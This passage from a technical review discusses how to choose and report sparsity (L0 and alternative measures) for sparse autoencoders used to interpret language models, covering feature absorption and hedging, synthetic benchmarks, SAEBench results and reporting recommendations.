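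The "short" latent carried the missing information instead. Its direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Removing the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's "starts with S" component, removing the rest had little effect.

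In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on some words that have the feature because a more specific latent represents it instead. Every use of "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" can represent both facts, which takes one fewer active latent and doesn't worsen reconstruction. A person who reads the general latent's strongest examples would label it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. In hundreds of public SAEs, absorption was more common at lower L0 and in wider dictionaries.

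Raising L0 can reduce precision. In the same SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision but low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal values because the results varied by letter. Still, these L0s are well below the roughly 200 that suited the broader set of probing tasks on the same model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single correct L0.

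### Feature hedging

Mixing can also happen because a dictionary has too few latents in total, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. In their clearest example, an SAE has one latent for two features. Feature 1 occurs on a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 occurs only alongside it, on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 alone, but it also includes some of feature 2. Its cosine similarity to feature 2 is about a quarter of its cosine similarity to feature 1.

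Hedging comes from minimising the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty. Feature 2 occurs only where the latent is already active, so mixing some of it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent the mixing. The same was true of anti-correlated features. When the features were positively correlated but could also occur separately, mixing made the latent fire on extra inputs, and a strong enough L1 penalty stopped the mixing.

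To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training. They then checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with an SAE trained for the same time without added latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, so changing the width to reduce one problem tends to worsen the other.

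A very low L0 increased hedging only slightly in this test. However, the test works by adding latents, which mainly reveals components of features that had no latent before, so it could easily miss mixing between features that each already have one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who regard mixing at low L0 as a kind of hedging caused by too few active latents.

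### A larger test with known features

The toy models are much simpler than a language model, with at most 50 features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a more specific feature can occur only with its parent. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

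An L0 of about 25, which is below the true value, worked well for most of the SAEs. This is consistent with an experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, where SAEs with only 25 latents had to represent 50 toy features. The 25 most common features had a true L0 of 7.6, and the best SAEs had an L0 near 7.6 rather than 11, the true L0 of all 50 features. The correct L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as the data.

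No setting made all the features correct. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it did in the first-letter experiments. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input on their own, had the highest average F1 for detecting true features, about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

Reconstruction at equal L0 was a poor guide here too. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed badly. SAEs that choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones missed, had the lowest error but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance, apparently by using chance overlaps between features, but matched the true features less well. An SAE can therefore beat a better dictionary on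 the usual plot of reconstruction against L0 for reasons unrelated to L0 being too low.

### Whether a real model has a true L0

All these synthetic experiments assume that features are separate directions that can be counted, but some features of language models are circular. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the number of latents given to each feature as a result of training that depends on the feature's shape and frequency. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle. Four latents, pointing in opposite directions along two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, usually with two active. Twelve latents spaced evenly around the circle need only one active at a time, but lose about 2% of the squared length. The same feature therefore usually adds 2 to L0 in the first dictionary and 1 in the second.

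Even for features that are single directions, the sparsest code may not be unique. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad that guarantees uniqueness only when the number of active features is below a limit, which is lower when the feature directions overlap more. If the largest cosine similarity between any two directions is 0.15, the guarantee covers at most three active features. Recovery often works well beyond this worst-case bound, but the theorem guarantees nothing at an L0 of 200.

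When the right L0 is unknown, researchers have to rely on performance at some task, and different tasks can favour different values. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAEs to help estimate a treatment's effect while accounting for other influences described in text. A lower L0 generally gave more accurate estimates and retained more data, but a higher L0 gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often. These results don't show which dictionary is closer to the model's features.

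Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low. Where labelled tasks exist, they suggest using it alongside other measures. They consider it most useful for models in fields such as biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to test. Using c_dec this way requires training many SAEs. A procedure that adjusts L0 during training to minimise c_dec worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

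The evidence that L0 can be too low is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular correct value. A person would have a quarter as many latents to read per token at an L0 of 50 as at 200, but the shorter list is less useful if its latents mix several features.

### The same problem with other measures

Replacing L0 with another sparsity measure would not remove the incentive to mix features. For example, suppose a general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and a specific one occurs on 5%, always together with the general one. Each has strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. A dictionary without absorption has one latent for each feature. With absorption, one latent represents both features together, and the other fires only when the general feature occurs alone. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

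| Measure | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mean L1, with decoder directions of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Effective count when both features are present | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to say which latents fire, coded separately | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Absorption scores better on every measure in the table. It would also score better on Gini and Hoyer for inputs with both features, because a code with one active latent is more concentrated than one with two equally active latents. Description length is also limited as a way to choose L0, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal error, which rarely exist at a single width.

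The alternative measures also have correct values. In the 50-feature experiment, strengths averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so an input with 11 active features has an L1 norm of about 11 and an effective count of about 10.8 at order 2. A dictionary that falls far below these values is leaving something out or merging features. But matching the correct value on one measure doesn't ensure matching it on the others. For instance, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty could have the correct L0 but too low an L1 norm because of shrinkage.

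For some data, there may be no penalty strength that works. Chaudhry and colleagues varied how much the true directions overlapped in synthetic data. All the kinds of SAE they tested reconstructed about equally well when there was almost no overlap, but when the overlap was strong, L1 SAEs produced either dense codes with heavy shrinkage or degenerate sparse codes, depending on the settings.

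## How rankings change with the measure, and which measure suits which use

Absorption improves every sparsity measure, but many other differences between dictionaries improve one measure and worsen another. The three example codes illustrate this. Code A has activations of 4, 4, 4 and 4; code B has 13, 1, 1 and 1; and code C has 10, 5.5 and five of 0.1. Lower scores mean sparser codes, except where marked in the table.

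| Measure | A | B | C | Sparsest first | Property behind the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | A = B, C | Weak latents count in full |
| L1 norm | 16 | 16 | 16 | A = B = C | Only the total matters |
| Thresholded L0, cut-off 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | C, A = B | Activations of 0.1 drop out |
| Thresholded L0, cut-off 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | B, C, A | B's activations of 1 drop out too |
| Thresholded L0, cut-off 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A, B, C | All of A drops out |
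| Latents that each prevent over 0.5 of squared error | 4 | 4 | 2 | C, A = B | Weak latents hardly affect the reconstruction |
| Lp quasi-norm, p = ½ | 64 | 43.6 | 50.2 | B, C, A | Uneven activations score lower |
| Sum of activations to the power 0.2 | 5.28 | 4.67 | 6.15 | B, A, C | A small p gives weak latents more weight |
| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.750 | 0.891 | 0.879 | B, C, A | Inequality |
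| Hoyer (higher is sparser) | 0.667 | 0.927 | 0.866 | B, C, A | Inequality |
| Theil (higher is sparser) | 2.00 | 3.01 | 2.82 | B, C, A | Inequality |
| Effective count, order 1 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 2.27 | B, C, A | Weak latents count for less |
| Effective count, order 2 | 4.00 | 1.49 | 1.96 | B, C, A | Weak latents count for even less |
| Latents covering 75% of activation | 3 | 1 | 2 | B, C, A | One latent dominates B |
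| Latents covering 95% of activation | 4 | 4 | 2 | C, A = B | Two latents dominate C |
| Bits, rounding step 0.5 | 36 | 36 | 18 | C, A = B | Rounding removes activations of 0.1 |
| Bits, rounding step 1/16 | 48 | 48 | 84 | A = B, C | Rounding keeps activations of 0.1 |

Each code is the sparsest by at least one measure. The order of A and C depends on how much weight the measure gives to C's five weak latents. The order of A and B depends on whether the measure responds to uneven activations. The exception is a cut-off of 5, where A ranks first only because all its activations are below the cut-off.

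### When two measures cannot disagree

When dictionaries have equal width and precision, L0 and the upper bound on description length always give the same ranking, whether for single codes or for averages over tokens. The tighter entropy-based figure can still differ between dictionaries with the same L0, as it did for P and Q.

For measures that satisfy the Robin Hood axiom, there is a simple test. Add up the share of activation held by the strongest latent, the strongest two, and so on:

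| Code | Strongest 1 | Strongest 2 | Strongest 3 | Strongest 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| B | 81% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| C | 63% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

B's share is at least as high as A's in every column, so every such measure ranks B as sparser than A. C's share starts above A's but ends below it, so such measures can rank A and C differently, as Gini and the sum of powers at p = 0.2 do.

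At a fixed width, Hoyer and the order 2 effective count always rank two single codes the same way, but their averages over tokens can rank two dictionaries differently. Suppose one dictionary has order 2 counts of 1 and 9 on two tokens, and another has 4.5 on both. With 16 latents, the first is less sparse by mean count (5 compared with 4.5) but sparser by mean Hoyer score (0.67 compared with 0.63).

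### Reconstruction and L0 as predictors of other results

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of real dictionaries, found similar reversals. It ran eight kinds of evaluation on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, and its main results are for Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the language model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and plain ReLU.

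Other evaluations gave different orders. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth on that list, but in the usual range of L0 they were best on five of the eight evaluations. P-annealing SAEs had less absorption than Gated SAEs, although they preserved predictions less well. Plain ReLU SAEs came last on the list, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

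The best L0 also depended on the evaluation:

| Evaluation | What it tests | L0 that tended to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether an explanation predicts where a latent fires | Low |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can detect a known concept | Often moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier | Often moderate |
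| Absorption | Whether general latents fail on particular words | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone | High, above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the evaluations into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

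Some of these evaluations have since turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them on repeated runs, on SAEs saved during training, and, where possible, on synthetic data with known features. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. On the synthetic data, a perfect dictionary got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores at the standard setting had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the decoder matched the true directions.

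SCR and TPP are two of the five evaluations that Matryoshka SAEs won. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing, and absorption, which Chanin did not test. RAVEL's overall score barely changed between repeated runs, but it needs a real language model, so nobody can check it against known features. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker than five wins out of eight suggest, though their good results on the synthetic benchmark described earlier support it.

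Sparse probing did better in Chanin's tests. For single features, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.76 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. For combinations of features, the correlation reached 0.87. But a probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise a latent that fires too often. In the synthetic data, the learned directions stayed accurate at a high L0 while the latents increasingly fired at the wrong times. The L0 of about 200 that suited probing on Gemma 2 2B may therefore be too high for someone who treats every firing as a detection.

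### SAEs at the same point on the plot

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and reconstruction error but learn very different features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. In the version where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

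Matryoshka SAEs did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test but had the best latents in the larger synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Differences between the datasets could explain this. Korznikov and colleagues packed independent features tightly into few dimensions, whereas the other dataset has looser packing and many hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle. When features in the second dataset varied more in strength, the ranking changed, and plain L1 SAEs matched the true directions best. Stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained but made latents slightly less accurate at detecting features.

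Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some of the SAE weights fixed at, or kept close to, random values. These restricted SAEs scored slightly lower than ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly higher on RAVEL (0.73 compared with 0.72). One version still left the decoder directions some room to change. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it. Even so, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

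Deshpande proves a related result for linear probes. Two reconstructions can have the same L0 and squared error, yet each can preserve a prediction task that the other distorts. In the GPT-2 experiment, the SAEs trained to preserve such predictions did better on 67–69% of random tasks, so the ordinary SAEs were better on some tasks. In a single matched pair of SAEs on Pythia, the extra training did not improve probes that used only a few latents.

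Reconstruction error remains popular partly because it is precise. Chanin compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sparse probing, and RAVEL's overall score. The metrics with a usable signal ranked these SAEs almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs. A small gain on a sparsity–reconstruction plot is therefore easy to measure, but the evaluations that could show whether it matters are often too noisy.

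### L0, interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models to find out whether dictionaries with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Overall it was 0.30, meaning that the two scores agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs. The correlation was highest among the sparsest SAEs:

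| Approximate L0 | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Each row covers just 15 SAEs and mixes three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the correlation. The correlation also disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, so among latents that steer well, the interpretable ones were no better than the rest.

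These correlations don't show whether a lower L0 improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using the tags on Stack Exchange posts to find and label suitable latents. With an L0 of about 10, their method came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting worked better. Switching to SAEs with a higher L0 made little difference. Choosing the right latent apparently matters more for steering than how many are active on average.

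### Comparisons that nobody has run

Nobody has published a study that scores one large set of language-model SAEs by L0, Gini, effective counts and bits, then tests which best predicts human understanding, probing or steering. The evidence above concerns L0 and reconstruction, so it shows weaknesses in the usual measures but not that any alternative is better.

The main evidence that description length can pick out an interpretable dictionary is still the experiment by Ayonrinde and colleagues on handwritten digits, where they judged the latents by eye. Three contributors to SAEBench explored an evaluation based on description length, according to the paper's list of contributions, but it isn't among the eight evaluations they published. A study comparing every measure in the table with the evaluation scores of the SAEBench dictionaries is still missing. It would not need any new training.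 The scores already exist, and computing the measures would mostly require running the dictionaries' encoders over the same text.

Until then, the choice of measure has to rest mainly on what each one counts.

### Matching the measure to the use

For someone reading the explanation of a single token, a thresholded or functional count is the best guide to how many latents are worth looking up. A latent's size alone can mislead. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two language models to find latents that should promote a particular word, then removed them one at a time. Removing one typically changed that word's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing another latent of matched norm that was active at the same position typically changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13.

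But Liu and Deng point out that some latents influence what the next layer attends to without favouring any particular word. A functional count based on a single word's score would miss these latents.

An audit of a whole dictionary needs its width, the number of dead latents, and a histogram of firing frequencies. These show how many latents an auditor must check, how often each fires, and whether a few account for most of the activity. They don't show whether the latents are correct. In another version of the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. The average latent in a BatchTopK SAE with the intended L0 fired equally often (20/3,200 = 0.625%), but that SAE recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

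Tracing a circuit means following how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers, so the number of connections matters as well as the number of active latents. Suppose one dictionary has 20 active latents that each affect 30 latents in the next layer, while another has 40 that each affect 5. The first has half the L0 but three times as many connections, 600 compared with 200.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off when they removed latents from GPT-2 Small one at a time. The changes in next-token scores were spread over 10–14% of the scores by the order 2 effective count, compared with 60% after removing one entry of the original activation vector. Latents had narrower effects in SAEs with a larger k, until the trend reversed at k = 512. But going from 14% to 10% narrows each latent's effects by less than a third, so doubling k would still increase the total number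 of effects to trace. These are effects on the model's output, and connections between latents might behave differently.

Bits are the most useful measure for comparing dictionaries of different widths, because L0 ignores width. They also help when one dictionary can activate fewer combinations of directions than another. Fel and colleagues use bits because their block dictionaries can activate only whole blocks, while an ordinary SAE can activate any combination of directions, so comparing the two at equal reconstruction error would be unfair.

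The number of bits can still fail to reflect the main effect of a change in width. With 7-bit activations and an L0 of 80, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raises the upper bound on the number of bits by under 10%, from 1,680 to 1,840. Over a similar range, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A wider dictionary doesn't always reconstruct better either. Among the SAEs that He and colleagues trained on attention outputs, those with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than those with 16,000 at the same L0.

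For probing and steering, researchers should choose a dictionary by its performance on the task and treat sparsity as secondary. The exception is a latent used directly as an alarm, for example to flag a type of request whenever it fires. False firings then matter, and a probe that sets its own threshold would hide them, so precision and recall at the threshold in use are better measures.

### Keeping L0 as the common axis

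L0 has practical advantages that none of the alternatives can match yet. It is easy to explain, nearly every earlier paper reports it, and several types of SAE can train for it directly. Gao and colleagues chose TopK partly because setting L0 in advance makes it simpler to compare models and try changes.

L0 is also useful as a control. Many SAEBench scores vary strongly with sparsity, so a new method tested at only one L0 could seem better just because its SAEs are more or less sparse than the baseline's. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training both the new method and its baseline at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Comparing them at matched L0 does not assume that a lower value is better.

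Other measures are worth reporting alongside L0 because L0 has not reflected important differences. The tanh penalty improved results on the usual plot but made latents harder to interpret, the frequency penalty removed most dense latents at the same L0, and in one synthetic test the correct dictionary scored worse on the plot than an incorrect one. These measures are also informative because researchers haven't trained their SAEs to do well on them.

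Researchers who report many measures could emphasise whichever one favours their method. They can reduce this risk by choosing the measure that suits the intended use before they see the results, and by publishing enough data for others to calculate the other measures. L0 should stay on the horizontal axis, because no alternative has yet been shown to predict useful results better.

### What to report

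Some papers already report more than L0. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) measures sparsity by both L0 and L1. But these two averages aren't enough to calculate a Gini index, a thresholded count or a description length. The most flexible solution is to publish a sample of the codes. At four bytes per active latent, 100,000 tokens with a mean L0 of 65 take up about 26 megabytes.

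The measure on the vertical axis needs the same care. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model kept 98.2% of its performance on a widely used scale where 0% is the result of setting the activations to zero. But its loss was no better than that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Reporting the raw losses lets readers make either comparison.

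Ranking SAEs by task score requires an estimate of the score's noise. On one public SAE, Chanin calculated that two automated interpretability scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the minimum was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

With the following data, a reader could recalculate any of the rankings above:

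- **The dictionary:** its width and decoder weights, the number of dead latents, and the scaling of the input vectors.
- **Each latent:** its firing frequency and a histogram of its activations over the full evaluation text, since a small sample would miss rare latents.
- **Each token in a shared sample:** the original vector, the active latents and their activations, with special tokens marked.
- **The language model:** its loss with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero.
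- **Each task:** the score from every run, the random seeds, and any threshold used.
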